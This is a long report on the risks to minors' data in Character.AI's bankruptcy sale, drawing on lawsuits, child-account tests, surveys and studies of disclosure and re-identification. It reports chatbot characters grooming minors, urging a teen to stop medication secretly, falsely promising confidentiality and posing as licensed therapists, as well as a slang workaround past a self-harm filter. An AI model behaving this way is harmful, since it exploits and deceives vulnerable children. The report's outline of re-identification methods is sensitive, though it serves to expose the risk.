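The petition shows how a character could draw out symptoms, and some characters also promised secrecy. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a therapist character that consumer groups tested, which told them that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". A teenager who believed that might well disclose more than on an ordinary app.

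Pennsylvania is asking for an order to stop the unlicensed practice of medicine. The order would restrict what characters can claim in future, but the petition includes no request about the health information that users have already given them.

### The company's answers and the settlements

In the Florida case, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the suit. According to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary by the free-speech group FIRE, the company compared its chatbot to other media against which similar claims had failed. The judge let the case go ahead in May 2025 and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the decision did not confirm the family's account.

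Google, which the Florida and Texas families also sued, stressed that it was a separate company from Character.AI. Michigan Public (2024) noted that Google had reportedly spent nearly $3 billion to rehire Character.AI's founders and license its technology.

Outside court, Character.AI pointed to its safety changes. The Kentucky Attorney General lists them to argue that they were inadequate. On the day Garcia sued, the company announced a pop-up that directed users to a suicide helpline when they typed certain phrases. In December 2024 it said it would limit minors to characters its staff had reviewed. In March 2025 it introduced a tool that showed parents how long their child spent on the service and with which characters, but not the content of the chats.

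The company told *60 Minutes* in late 2025 that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". That claim is hard to reconcile with the timing of the pop-up, which came two years after the service opened to the public and after all of the quoted chats by Sewell, J.F. and Juliana.

Law360 reported that court filings on 7 January 2026 showed Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle the families' lawsuits, including those over the two suicides. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that the amount is undisclosed. Kentucky sued on 8 January and Pennsylvania in May, so neither state's case was part of the agreement.

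The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case in October 2026, the month Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. There was no trial, so the public never learned what was in the company's own copies of the chats, including the original wording of the replies marked "edited". Jones writes that it is still unknown whether Sewell's chats remain in the company's data.

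## Tests with child accounts, surveys and studies of donated chats

The chats quoted in the lawsuits show how bad a conversation could get, but not how often such conversations happened, because lawyers selected the chats. Researchers have posed as children, surveyed teenagers and analysed real chats. Their results suggest that sexual role-play was common among minors using companion chatbots, and that tens of thousands of the Character.AI accounts registered to minors probably contain it. The evidence on suicide and self-harm is much weaker.

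### Adults posing as children

The largest test of Character.AI with child accounts is ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). The group, which campaigns for families, worked with the Heat Initiative, a child safety organisation. Adult researchers set up accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15 and talked to 50 characters for about 50 hours. They logged 669 harmful replies, about one every five minutes.

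The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296 replies. The researchers put another 173 under emotional manipulation, 98 under violence and harm to self or others, 58 under mental health risks and 44 under racism and hate speech.

Every account was registered to a minor, and the testers also stated the child's age within the first five minutes of each conversation, so the company had ways to tell that these users were children. The 12-year-old's account gave her age as 13, the youngest the service allowed. The group published its full transcripts, so anyone can check how the researchers classified a reply.

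Their definition of grooming covered simulated sexual acts, but also flirting, excessive praise, offers of gifts and cuddling. Many parents would object to an adult character doing any of this with a 12-year-old, but not all of the 296 replies are sexually explicit.

The choice of characters probably raised the count too, because the more engaging ones had more time to say something harmful. The researchers chatted with each of the 50 for 15 minutes, then for at least another half hour with each of the 26 that offered ideas of their own and showed curiosity about the user.

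Testers can also steer a chat, and these researchers sometimes brought up sensitive topics to see what would happen. According to the summary, a character based on a football star offered cannabis to a 15-year-old. In the longer account, the tester suggested a beer, the character said he had already smoked cannabis, and the tester asked for some. Other cases are harder to blame on the tester. When a 13-year-old persona mentioned that she took medication for depression, a *Star Wars* character suggested that she stop taking it and hide this from her parents.

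In one exchange, a tester tried to describe self-harm in plain words, and the service blocked the message and offered a helpline. The tester then used a slang term, and the character replied that it sounded nice. Teenagers know such slang too, so a simple word search of the archive would miss some of these chats.

The test was also more recent than the chats quoted in the lawsuits. ParentsTogether Action's researchers created their accounts after the company's safety changes of December 2024 and March 2025, and still had sexual conversations with characters. Minors' chats from 2025 therefore probably include some sexual material.

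Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* reports similar results from a risk assessment with Stanford Brainstorm, a mental health lab, in which testers easily got round Character.AI's restrictions for teenagers.

How a tester responds to a chatbot can change the result, even when the subject stays the same. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots for *SAFE-Teen*. They varied how the teenager responded and whether the chatbot had instructions written with teenagers in mind. Without those instructions, most of the chatbots failed more often on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse when the simulated teenager pushed back on an answer, with failure rates rising by 10 to 12 percentage points. A persistent tester will therefore find more harm than a passive one, and real teenagers vary just as much in how they respond.

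ParentsTogether Action's test is good evidence that a child could easily reach a sexual conversation on Character.AI in 2025. It does not show how often real children had one, since they may have spent their time on adventure stories or left when a character began to flirt.

### Adults posing as patients

In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested "therapist" characters for two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. Jones reports that the attorneys general quoted this test in their October notice.

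The testers searched Character.AI for "therapy", "therapist" and "psychiatrist". They chose the four most used general therapist characters and the most used psychiatrist, and had one conversation with each. Their script's user was an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with a recent change of antidepressant.

The characters at first discouraged the user from stopping the medication abruptly. Later, two of the five supported coming off it under their own supervision, and one of those told the user to follow its advice over the doctor's. All five said the conversation was confidential.

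The script prompted some of this, because the user complained that the psychiatrist was wrong and was "messing things up". But real patients complain about their doctors too, and a safe system has to handle that. More importantly, the scripted user was an adult, so the test shows little about how these characters answered children.

We can learn more about the archive from the characters' usage counts. By 14 January 2026, the five characters had 18.6 million interactions in total. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes an interaction on Character.AI as a message exchange, so one talkative user can account for thousands of them.

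The five "therapists" received a lot of messages, but few by Character.AI's standards. Kieserman and colleagues collected data on 1,468 of the most popular characters in 2025, and half of them had at least 28.8 million interactions each. More than 700 characters therefore each had more traffic than these five combined. The consumer groups' search terms missed characters labelled as psychologists, so the total for all such characters is higher. Still, most of the archive is probably role-play with other kinds of character, and much of the talk about distress may be in those chats too.

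### What teenagers tell surveys

Surveys include teenagers who have never had a bad experience with a chatbot. The Pew Research Center surveyed US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that 9% had used Character.AI, compared with 59% for ChatGPT. The figure for Character.AI was 14% among teenagers from lower- and middle-income households, according to ConnectSafely's *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills*.

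The 9% result allows a check on the company's count of 2.1 million accounts registered to minors. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17, and 9% of them is about 1.9 million, or roughly 1.5 to 2.3 million allowing for sampling error. The two figures cover different dates, and some teenagers will have given an adult age or opened several accounts. Even so, the match suggests that the number of real children behind the accounts is probably close to two million.

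Pew also asked the 1,458 teenagers it surveyed what they used chatbots for. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% had used one for emotional support or advice, 16% for casual conversation and more than half for schoolwork. These answers cover all chatbots. The shares for emotional support and casual conversation would probably be higher among Character.AI's users, since the service is built around conversation.

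Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports much higher figures from a survey in which nearly three in four teenagers had used AI companions and about half used them regularly. The definition of a companion explains part of the gap. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) notes that the survey of 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025 counted general tools such as ChatGPT as well as apps like Character.AI.

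The survey tried to exclude homework help. Slides by Michael Robb, who co-wrote it, show that the questionnaire ruled out tools that "just answer questions" and gave examples of what counted, such as chatting about your day or role-playing with fictional characters. But a teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably have said yes, and some who had used it only for homework may have too. The result is therefore a poor guide to how many teenagers used a service like Character.AI.

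Axios reports that 34% of those who used companions said they had felt uncomfortable with how one had behaved. The behavior could have been a sexual remark or just something odd.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a newer survey, also covered younger children. A polling firm questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for it in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is nearly a third of all the children surveyed. The share was 48% among AI users who found it hard to make friends and 31% among those who didn't find it hard at all.

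Pew's 12% and this result may be more compatible than they look. "Emotional support" sounds more serious than discussing a personal problem, and the 2026 survey included children who discussed one less than once a month. The surveys were also six months apart, at a time when AI use was growing quickly.

In the 2026 survey, 17% of children who used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of these children had told a trusted adult about the most recent time. Character.AI had already closed open-ended chat to minors by then, so the survey is weak evidence about its service. But if children in earlier years told adults just as rarely, parents will know about only a fraction of the troubling chats in the archive.

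Children may also hide such chats from surveys. Pew recruited teenagers through their parents, and a 14-year-old who has had sexual conversations with a chatbot has good reason not to mention them. People also remember their phone use poorly. Survey figures for intimate chats are more likely to be too low than too high, unless a loose definition inflates them.

### Chats donated by adults

For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI and analysed chats donated by 237 of them. The donated chats contained 464,687 messages across 4,664 sessions, or about 100 messages a session.

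Romantic or intimate role-play, a broad category that includes affection as well as sex, appeared in 68% of the sessions. Emotional and social support, including talk of personal difficulties and health, appeared in 80%, and "risky and dark" role-play involving illicit or taboo scenarios appeared in 31%. The themes overlap, and a long session could contain all of them.

The researchers separately examined the conversations in which users revealed the most about themselves. Of these, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. These percentages do not apply to Character.AI chats as a whole.

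An AI model summarised each session and another sorted the summaries. Human checkers agreed with the results more than 90% of the time. Some of the paper's other numbers are harder to accept. Zhang and colleagues write that 92.9% of donors had at least one companionship-type conversation, but that the figure was 47.8% among donors who had not named companionship as their main use. Both can be right only if most donors had named companionship, but just 11.8% of the full survey sample did. The main text gives the theme percentages as shares of all donated sessions, while a figure caption suggests they may cover only conversations related to companionship. If so, the themes' shares of all sessions are lower.

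The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and accepted only those who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three characters. This excluded people who tried the service once and left, and the archive contains many such accounts. Donors chose which chats to hand over for a $20 bonus. Some will have held back the most embarrassing ones, which would make the sample tamer than donors' chats as a whole.

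All the donors were at least 18 when they took part. But the study period ran from November 2022 to January 2025, so a donor who was 18 at the end could have been 15 or 16 at the start. A few of the donated chats may therefore have come from minors.

The characters' descriptions are consistent with the donated chats. Kieserman and colleagues read the descriptions that users wrote for 2,468 characters, some popular and some chosen at random. They judged that 63% of the popular characters and 51% of the random ones set up an intimate relationship with the user, such as a spouse or a secret crush. Among the popular characters, 22% had descriptions connected with violence. About a fifth of the popular characters with a stated age included someone aged 13 to 17.

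A character description shows what its writer wanted, but users can take the story elsewhere. The random sample still shows that romance was a standard subject across the service, well beyond a few famous characters.

In *Me and My Bot* (2026), an analysis of Reddit communities about AI companions, sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots. Romance and companionship were each the main subject of about six times as many. Some of these communities ban explicit material, and people may not want to discuss their sex lives with strangers, so private chats are likely to be much more sexual than the public discussion of them.

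### What children type

The best evidence on minors comes from a parental monitoring app. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2026), Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues analysed what 3,363 US users under 18 typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. The children's parents had installed Aura, which can record typing through its own keyboard. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells Aura.

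The researchers grouped everything a child typed into one app on one day, then used an AI model to label the themes. Human coders checked a sample, and the model's labels matched theirs fairly well. The table counts each group as one day of use.

| Theme | Share of users | Share of days of use |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool, including for homework | 83% | 62% |
| Violence | 21% | 15% |
| Sexual role-play | 16% | 15% |
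| Romantic role-play | 15% | 8% |
| Talking to the chatbot as a friend | 25% | 6% |
| Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 12% | 3% |
| Support for anger or frustration | 8% | 1% |

About one child in six had typed sexual role-play, which the researchers defined as explicitly sexual or erotic. These children did so on an average of about 12 days, compared with about three days for children who sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness. A relatively small group of children can therefore produce a large share of the sexual chats in an archive.

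The figures cover all 88 apps, and ChatGPT accounts for much of the use. Maheux and colleagues found that companion apps, including Character.AI, had more sexual and romantic role-play and more violence. So the rate among children who used Character.AI was probably above 16%, though some of them will have typed their sexual role-play into other apps.

Sexual role-play appeared on 11% to 19% of days of use among children under 12, while sexual or romantic role-play appeared on only 2% to 8% of days at 16 and 17. Part of the difference is probably that older teenagers used AI more for tasks such as answering questions or writing, which lowers the share of days with role-play. These tasks came up on about 80% of days at 16 and 17, against roughly half among children under 12. The youngest group is also small, with 429 users, and a parent or older sibling may have done some of the typing on a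 shared tablet. But if even part of the pattern is real, Character.AI's minimum age of 13 is not very reassuring, because a younger child could enter a false birthday.

Maheux and colleagues think their figures are more likely to be too low, because the children's parents paid to supervise them. That is plausible, since a child who knows a parent may be watching will hold back. But parents may also buy such an app because they are worried about a child, which would push the figures up. It is unclear which effect is larger.

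The keyboard recorded only what the child typed. If a character made a sexual advance and the child changed the subject, the researchers could not see the advance. Character.AI's copy of the chat would contain both sides.

### Where the studies agree and differ

All three kinds of study suggest that romance and sex are ordinary parts of companion chat. ParentsTogether Action found such content easy to reach on a child's account, Zhang and colleagues found romance in most of the adults' donated sessions, and Maheux and colleagues found sexual role-play among a substantial minority of children. The surveys provide less evidence about sex, but they show that many children discuss personal matters with chatbots.

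The studies found emotional support in 80% of the adults' sessions but on only 3% of the children's days of use. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues counted whole conversations that touched on personal difficulties, while Maheux and colleagues looked for a child seeking help with feelings such as sadness or anxiety. The adults' chats also came only from Character.AI. Young people may also cope with distress through role-play instead of asking for help, as Maheux and colleagues suggest, and software looking for direct requests would miss that.

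### A rough estimate for the archive

No study has sampled minors' chats from Character.AI's own records. The evidence supports a rough range for sexual role-play, but only with some generous assumptions:

- Each of the 2.1 million accounts belongs to a different child.
- Between a third of the accounts and all of them contain real conversations.
- Between 10% and 30% of the accounts with real conversations include sexual role-play typed by the child.

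The rates in the last assumption are guesses, one below and one above the 16% that Maheux and colleagues found. The lower rate allows for Character.AI's filters and for children who tried the service only briefly, and the higher allows for the heavier sexual use of companion apps.

These assumptions give a range of 70,000 to 630,000 accounts. If half of the accounts contain real conversations and the rate is 16%, the estimate is about 170,000. The low end is more certain than the high end, and it is thousands of times the number of children in the lawsuits. The range doesn't count minors who registered as adults, or chats in which only the character's messages were sexual.

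The data can't support an estimate for suicide and self-harm. Maheux and colleagues had no separate category for either, and ParentsTogether Action counted self-harm together with violence. The 18% figure for suicidal thoughts comes from adults' most personal conversations. The 12% of children who sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness can't be used instead, because most lonely teenagers are not suicidal, and some suicidal teenagers will have expressed it only through a character in a story.

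## What weeks of role-play leave on record

An account counted in the estimate for sexual role-play may hold one evening's chat or a year of chats. The long-running chats are probably the most sensitive, because people tend to tell a companion chatbot more as they get used to it.

### How a story turns into a confidence

Suppose a 14-year-old girl has fallen out with her best friend. If she types "how to make up with a friend" into a search engine, the log will contain a topic and a time. If she asks an assistant such as ChatGPT, she may add a few details about the quarrel. With a character who plays her classmate, she might mention it halfway through a story set at a school of magic. The classmate asks what the friend said and takes her side. When she comes back the next evening, the classmate asks how things went, and she explains that she can't talk about it at home because her parents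 are separating.

After two evenings the chat covered a friendship, a family break-up and the girl's feelings about both, though she only meant to play a story. The character did nothing harmful. It stayed in its role, used what she had said earlier, asked friendly questions and was available when she returned.

Hengesbach and Winters found that Character.AI also encouraged people to return by sending regular emails announcing a new message from a character. Users had to go back to the chat to read the whole message. The chat screen looked like an ordinary text conversation but showed no dates or times, so users could easily lose track of how long a story had lasted. The company almost certainly logged the times, and Kentucky alleges that it measured each session.

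A character's memory is limited because an AI model can only take in so much text at once. Character.AI offered better memory to paying subscribers. The stored copy of the chat has no such limit. If the girl's account of her parents' separation was no longer in the character's memory after a month, the company would still have her messages about it.

### Experiments on memory and warmth

Researchers have tested parts of this process, mostly with adults. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) asked 24 university students to talk to a voice chatbot for about five minutes a day over ten days. The chatbot retrieved pieces of earlier conversations and opened each new session by referring to the last one. After every session, the students rated the chatbot on a seven-point scale.

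Students' comfort with discussing personal and wide-ranging topics rose by about 0.08 points a session, or roughly 0.7 points over the ten days. It was the only one of five ratings that clearly rose. When students felt that the chatbot remembered and understood them, they tended to be more comfortable disclosing things in the next session. One student gave up on building a relationship with the chatbot after it forgot their cat's name.

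This is suggestive, but the study had no comparison group that used a forgetful chatbot. Students also felt that the chatbot remembered them better after sessions they had enjoyed, so some may have opened up because they liked it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with warmer or colder versions of an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotion and showed more interest in the user. These versions made people only slightly more comfortable sharing personal information (by about 2.5 percentage points).

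The topic made a bigger difference. People assigned to emotional topics were about 4 points more comfortable sharing than those discussing politics in the first week, and about 9 points more comfortable in the fourth. Repeated personal conversations therefore seem to matter more than a friendly tone. People were fairly comfortable with every version of the model, so a chatbot doesn't need to be especially charming for them to confide in it.

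Characters can also invite users to disclose something personal by doing so themselves. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes a three-week study by Lee and colleagues in which a chatbot's disclosures about itself led users to disclose more deeply. The character that told J.F. it hurt itself when it was sad did much the same thing, whether or not anyone designed it to.

In an experiment by Ho and colleagues, which the same paper summarises, emotional disclosure had similar effects whether people thought they were talking to a chatbot or a person. This suggests that believing the listener is a machine may not make much difference. The experiment did not test how well a real chatbot responds, because trained humans held the conversations in both cases.

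### A year later, and in users' own words

The experiments lasted a month at most, but *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey were disclosing more to them at the second. Early intensity predicted later disclosure about twice as strongly as early disclosure did.

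The survey doesn't prove that heavy use caused people to disclose more, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not complete the second round. People who disclosed more also spent less time with others in person. The archive may contain things some of them had told nobody else.

For *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 adults, most of whom mainly used Replika, another companion chatbot. One described starting with "basic things" and sharing more as the chatbot came to seem human. Some shared more than they had intended because the chatbot remembered them and gave emotional responses. One was more careful with ChatGPT, calling it "the very intelligent box that I put information into".

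Another interviewee said that with Replika there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". The comparison with a friend who might gossip is reasonable, but it leaves out the company that holds the chat. Most of those interviewed did give the company some thought, and several used false names or held back photos. But several worried more about a company losing their chats than about it collecting too much, which helps explain why users might leave months of intimate conversation on its servers.

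### Two hours a day for four weeks

According to the US Trustee's filing, Character.AI users average two hours a day, or 56 hours of conversation in four weeks. That equals 67 therapy sessions of 50 minutes, or more than a year of weekly appointments. It is also far more than the experiments tested. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues talked for at most three and a half hours over the month, a total the average Character.AI user would pass on the second day.

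The two-hour average covers all active users, so minors may have spent more or less time than that. A few very heavy users can also pull an average well above what most people spend, and the total probably includes browsing for characters as well as chatting. But even half an hour a day adds up to 14 hours in four weeks, enough for a user to mention many things in passing.

### What teenagers describe

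The studies of memory and warmth provide little evidence about children. Some of the best recent evidence on teenagers' attachment comes from *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), which analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots. An AI model had classified the writers as probably aged 13 to 17. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as teenagers' were correct, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts.

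Some writers used role-play to talk about themselves indirectly. One found it easier to describe panic through a scene than to explain it to someone. Another approached painful experiences through invented scenarios because the distance made those experiences easier to handle. A Character.AI user could say things in a chat because no real person was there to judge them.

Attachment could make it hard to leave the chatbot. One writer knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though doing so would hurt it. Another woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. Some characters acted upset when users said they would be away for a while, which may have added to the guilt.

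Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their sample can't show how common these experiences are. They also paraphrased the posts to protect the writers. The accounts are still useful because they describe teenagers deliberately putting real distress into a story.

### Promises of secrecy

In the 2026 test by Hengesbach and Winters, testers asked the five "therapist" characters, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" All five promised confidentiality. Two of their replies later appeared in the bankruptcy filings.

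Smalley reports that the US Trustee's filing quotes a character that said, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." According to Jones, the states' October notice quotes another character that said, "Your privacy is my top priority", and ended its assurance with "That's a promise."

Both quotations match replies that Hengesbach and Winters had published. The Trustee and the states therefore relied on the same small test, and their filings are not independent evidence that such promises were common.

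The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint to regulators, quotes an earlier Character.AI therapist character that claimed to be licensed. When asked about confidentiality, the character said the only exception would be a subpoena or another legal requirement. The psychiatrist character in the 2026 test made an exception for a risk of harm. Real therapists explain similar limits to their patients, so these details could make a false promise more convincing.

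The promises were false because a character has no control over the records, and the company's written policy allowed it to use and share what people typed. An on-screen warning read "everything being said is fiction". This might lead a user to doubt a character's medical degree, but nothing in it indicated that the company kept the chat.

The number of children who received such promises is unknown. The testers asked about privacy directly, which many teenagers may never have done. But a character reportedly promised Juliana Peralta secrecy after asking her for a secret, so a child could receive such a promise without raising the subject.

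### Telling fiction from confession

If a boy playing a runaway prince writes that his father hits him, the same words could describe something that happened to him, something that happened to a friend, or something he invented for the plot. A line about wanting to disappear could likewise be a wish or a piece of dialogue.

The AI model wrote about half of the messages, so some of the most alarming passages in a child's account may not be the child's words. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a user who set up a character as a parent, but the character kept turning the relationship sexual. Another user told a character that they were underage, and it continued with sexual language and unwanted touching in the story. A third sometimes rewrote the chatbot's messages to remove unwanted advances. A search for explicit words would flag children who tried to stop a sexual scene as well as those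 who started one.

Someone reading the chats later might mistake a horror story for a threat, or a sexual scene for an account of real experience. They might also dismiss a cry for help as part of the plot, which is especially likely when teenagers use a character's panic to describe their own. Sewell Setzer's last message, about coming home, could also be read as part of the story.

Context can help a reader interpret a worrying line. The reader could look at the opening scene, see whether the same trouble comes up with several characters, and check whether it continues after the story changes. A full history is much better for this than a screenshot, but somebody then has to read far more of the child's private conversation.

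One person in the Reddit study sometimes remembered an event and couldn't tell whether it had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. This is a single account, but it suggests that asking users years later would not always settle which it was.

Uncertainty about whether a scene is true also gives the child little protection. A classmate or relative who saw a leaked scene might believe it. The child would then have to explain that it was fiction or, if it was true, deny it.

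### Therapy notes, diaries and search logs

In their filings, the states compare some characters to therapists, but a stored chat differs from a therapist's notes in important ways. The table compares how U.S. law generally treats stored chats and three other kinds of intimate record.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can usually read it | Legal confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy notes | The therapist | The therapist and others the law allows, sometimes including parents | Strong, with exceptions such as a serious risk of harm |
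| Diary | The diarist | Anyone who gets hold of it | No professional duty, and a court may order its disclosure |
| Search log | The user types the searches and a company records them | The user and the company | No professional duty, but privacy law and the company's policy may apply |
| Character.AI chat | The user and an AI model | The user and the company, and a buyer if the chats are sold | No professional duty, but privacy law and the company's policy may apply |

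In law, then, the archive is closest to a search log. Its contents can be much closer to a diary or a therapy session.

A therapist's notes are usually a summary, written by someone who could ask what the patient meant, and they may leave out embarrassing details that don't matter for treatment. A stored chat keeps the exact words, including those details, and nobody may ever have asked whether a line was true. A therapist also has a professional responsibility to respond when a patient talks about suicide, while a company can store the same disclosure without anyone reading it.

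A diary can be as frank as a role-play chat, but the diarist decides what to write without a partner asking the next question, and she can keep the diary in a drawer or burn it. Stealing a diary also exposes only one child's secrets, while a company's archive holds those of a great many children in one place.

Search logs can also reveal a great deal, especially searches about symptoms, sex or pregnancy. They may be easier to interpret in one respect, because people rarely search in character, but they usually lack the explanation that a conversation provides. A search for "panic attack" could come from a frightened child or from one doing homework, while a long chat may include what happened, who was there and how the child felt afterwards.

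Companion chatbots differ less from general assistants now that many assistants remember past conversations, and people tell assistants personal things too. Hengesbach and Winters cite a *Washington Post* analysis of tens of thousands of public ChatGPT conversations, in which emotional conversations were common and users often shared highly personal details. Weeks of role-play will usually reveal more than a single question to an assistant would, but weeks of personal conversation with an assistant could be just as intimate, and perhaps easier to take literally.

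### How much of it is harmless fiction

Much of the archive is probably harmless. In the keyboard study of US children, about five in six had typed no sexual role-play into any AI app. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that some people treat their relationship with a companion chatbot as a game. The Congressional Research Service says some studies find that users' typical experiences may be positive, but warns that much of the evidence comes from short studies or from companies.

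Some teenagers object to adults treating these apps as mainly sexual. One post in the Reddit study said that many teenagers used them for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments. A boy who role-plays fighting dragons for a month may leave a record of 56 hours of chat that contains almost nothing he would mind a stranger reading. The size of the archive is therefore a poor guide to how much private information it contains, and having an account doesn't mean a child has confided in a character.

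But a chat can be good for a child and still be very private. One Character.AI user tried out different pronouns in a chat and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit them. Another practised romantic conversations and gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Both thought the chats had helped. If the first user had not yet told their family, though, a leak could do them serious harm.

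The argument that role-play is harmless fiction is a better defence of role-play than of selling the records. If it is right, fewer children probably have something to lose from a sale, but that does little for those who have confided in a character. A seller cannot easily remove the confessions and keep the fiction, because both may appear in the same story. Someone, or some software, would first have to read the chats and decide which parts were real.

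## How a chat history can be traced to a child

A stranger who reads a child's confession can do far more harm with it if they know who the child is. Sometimes the child is easy to identify because the profile contains a real name or an email address built from one. If it doesn't, someone with the archive could try using the IP addresses logged with the chats, which may lead to a household, or details in the chats that may fit only one person.

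### What an IP address reveals

An IP address by itself usually shows which provider runs the connection and roughly where the connection is, but it never includes a person's name. The location may be a city or only a region, and it is sometimes wrong.

A family at home normally shares one IP address. *Characterizing web pornography consumption from passive measurements* (2019), a study of one provider's traffic, separated users by browser because several people might use the same subscription. But the archive is already divided by account, so once someone has found the house, the stated age and the chats will often be enough to tell which family member was writing.

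To find the house, someone would need another record that links the IP address to a name. The internet provider has the best one, a log of which customer, usually a parent, was using the address at a given time. Providers don't normally give these logs to private companies, but the police or a party to a lawsuit can obtain them through legal process. Providers also delete old logs, so many of those covering chats from 2023 are probably gone.

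Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, may have records linking the same IP address to a street address, an email address or a phone's advertising ID. A buyer may be able to get these records without going to court, although the matches can be wrong or out of date.

A leaked database can also link an IP address to a household. If a mother ordered shoes online and the shop's records later leaked, they might contain her name, her home address and the IP address she ordered from. A match with the chat's IP address would be convincing only if she placed the order around the time of the chat, because her internet provider could have assigned the same IP address to another customer a month later.

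Shared IP addresses are the biggest obstacle to tracing a chat to a child. According to *Enhanced Performance and Privacy for TLS over TCP Fast Open* (2019), large networks can put several thousand devices behind one address, which makes it useless for tracking any single device. Mobile networks often do this, so a chat sent over mobile data may be impossible to trace by its address. The address of a chat sent over a school's Wi-Fi wouldn't reveal the child's home, but it might reveal the school.

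IP addresses also change. *Why IP-based Subject Access Requests Are Denied?* (2021) cites a study by Mishra and colleagues in which users kept an address for 9.3 days on average. But 70% of them had at least one address that stayed the same for more than two months, which leaves plenty of time for the same address to be recorded somewhere else.

A new IP address offers some protection against an ordinary website tracker, which may no longer recognise the user. *Das Internet-Adressbuch bedroht unsere Privatsphäre* (2017) describes a method for recognising people by their browsing habits after their address changes. Whoever holds the archive wouldn't need this method, because the user logs in and the account links all the addresses. After a few months, these might include those of the child's home, school and grandparents' house, a combination few other people share.

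A small number of devices are even easier to follow. Under IPv6, the newer addressing system, some devices keep part of their address when they change networks. *IPv6 Hitlists at Scale* (2023) found 66,187 such devices that seemed to be moving around with their owners, or 0.44% of those it examined.

### Narrowing two million accounts to one

Over months of chat, a teenager may mention a school, a town, relatives, an illness and the date of a birthday party. None of these details identifies anyone alone, but together they rule people out very quickly. Suppose someone starts with the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors and knows three things about one child:

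- The child lives in a town that has 1 in 10,000 of the accounts, which leaves about 210.
- The child is in a school year shared by 1 in 5 of those, which leaves 42.
- The child has an illness that affects 1 in 100 of those, which leaves 0.42, or fewer than one on average.

A child who fits all three facts may not be the only match, even though the expected number of other matching accounts is below one, at about 0.42. The chance that no other account matches is e<sup>−0.42</sup>, or about 66%. Adding a fourth fact that is true of 1 in 10 accounts raises that chance to about 96%.

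The calculation assumes that the accounts are evenly spread and that the facts are independent, but neither is quite true. Friends tend to join an app together, so some schools will have far more accounts than others. Some facts also overlap. A child's school and bus route reveal much the same thing, so learning the second rules out fewer people than the calculation suggests.

Finding the only matching account also doesn't reveal the child's name. The United States has about ten times as many people aged 13 to 17 as there are accounts registered to minors, so the same three facts would fit about four teenagers in the town. A stranger would need another detail, such as a brother's name, to tell them apart. A classmate or cousin might recognise the child from a single story, so people who already know the child are the most likely to identify them.

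The two routes also work together. If the child never mentions the town, an IP address may supply it.

Researchers knew long before modern AI that people could be identified from data with their names removed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites an estimate from around 2000 that ZIP code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. In 2006, AOL published users' search histories without their names, and reporters soon identified a woman from her searches. Identifying someone this way used to take skilled people a lot of work, but AI has made it much easier.

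### What AI models can infer about a writer

An AI model can read months of messages in minutes and infer things the writer never stated. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people directly stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then used an AI model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest.

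The researchers scored the answers with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and wrong guesses and equals 1 when every answer is right. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. Country was the easiest to identify, probably in part because Brazilians wrote in Portuguese.

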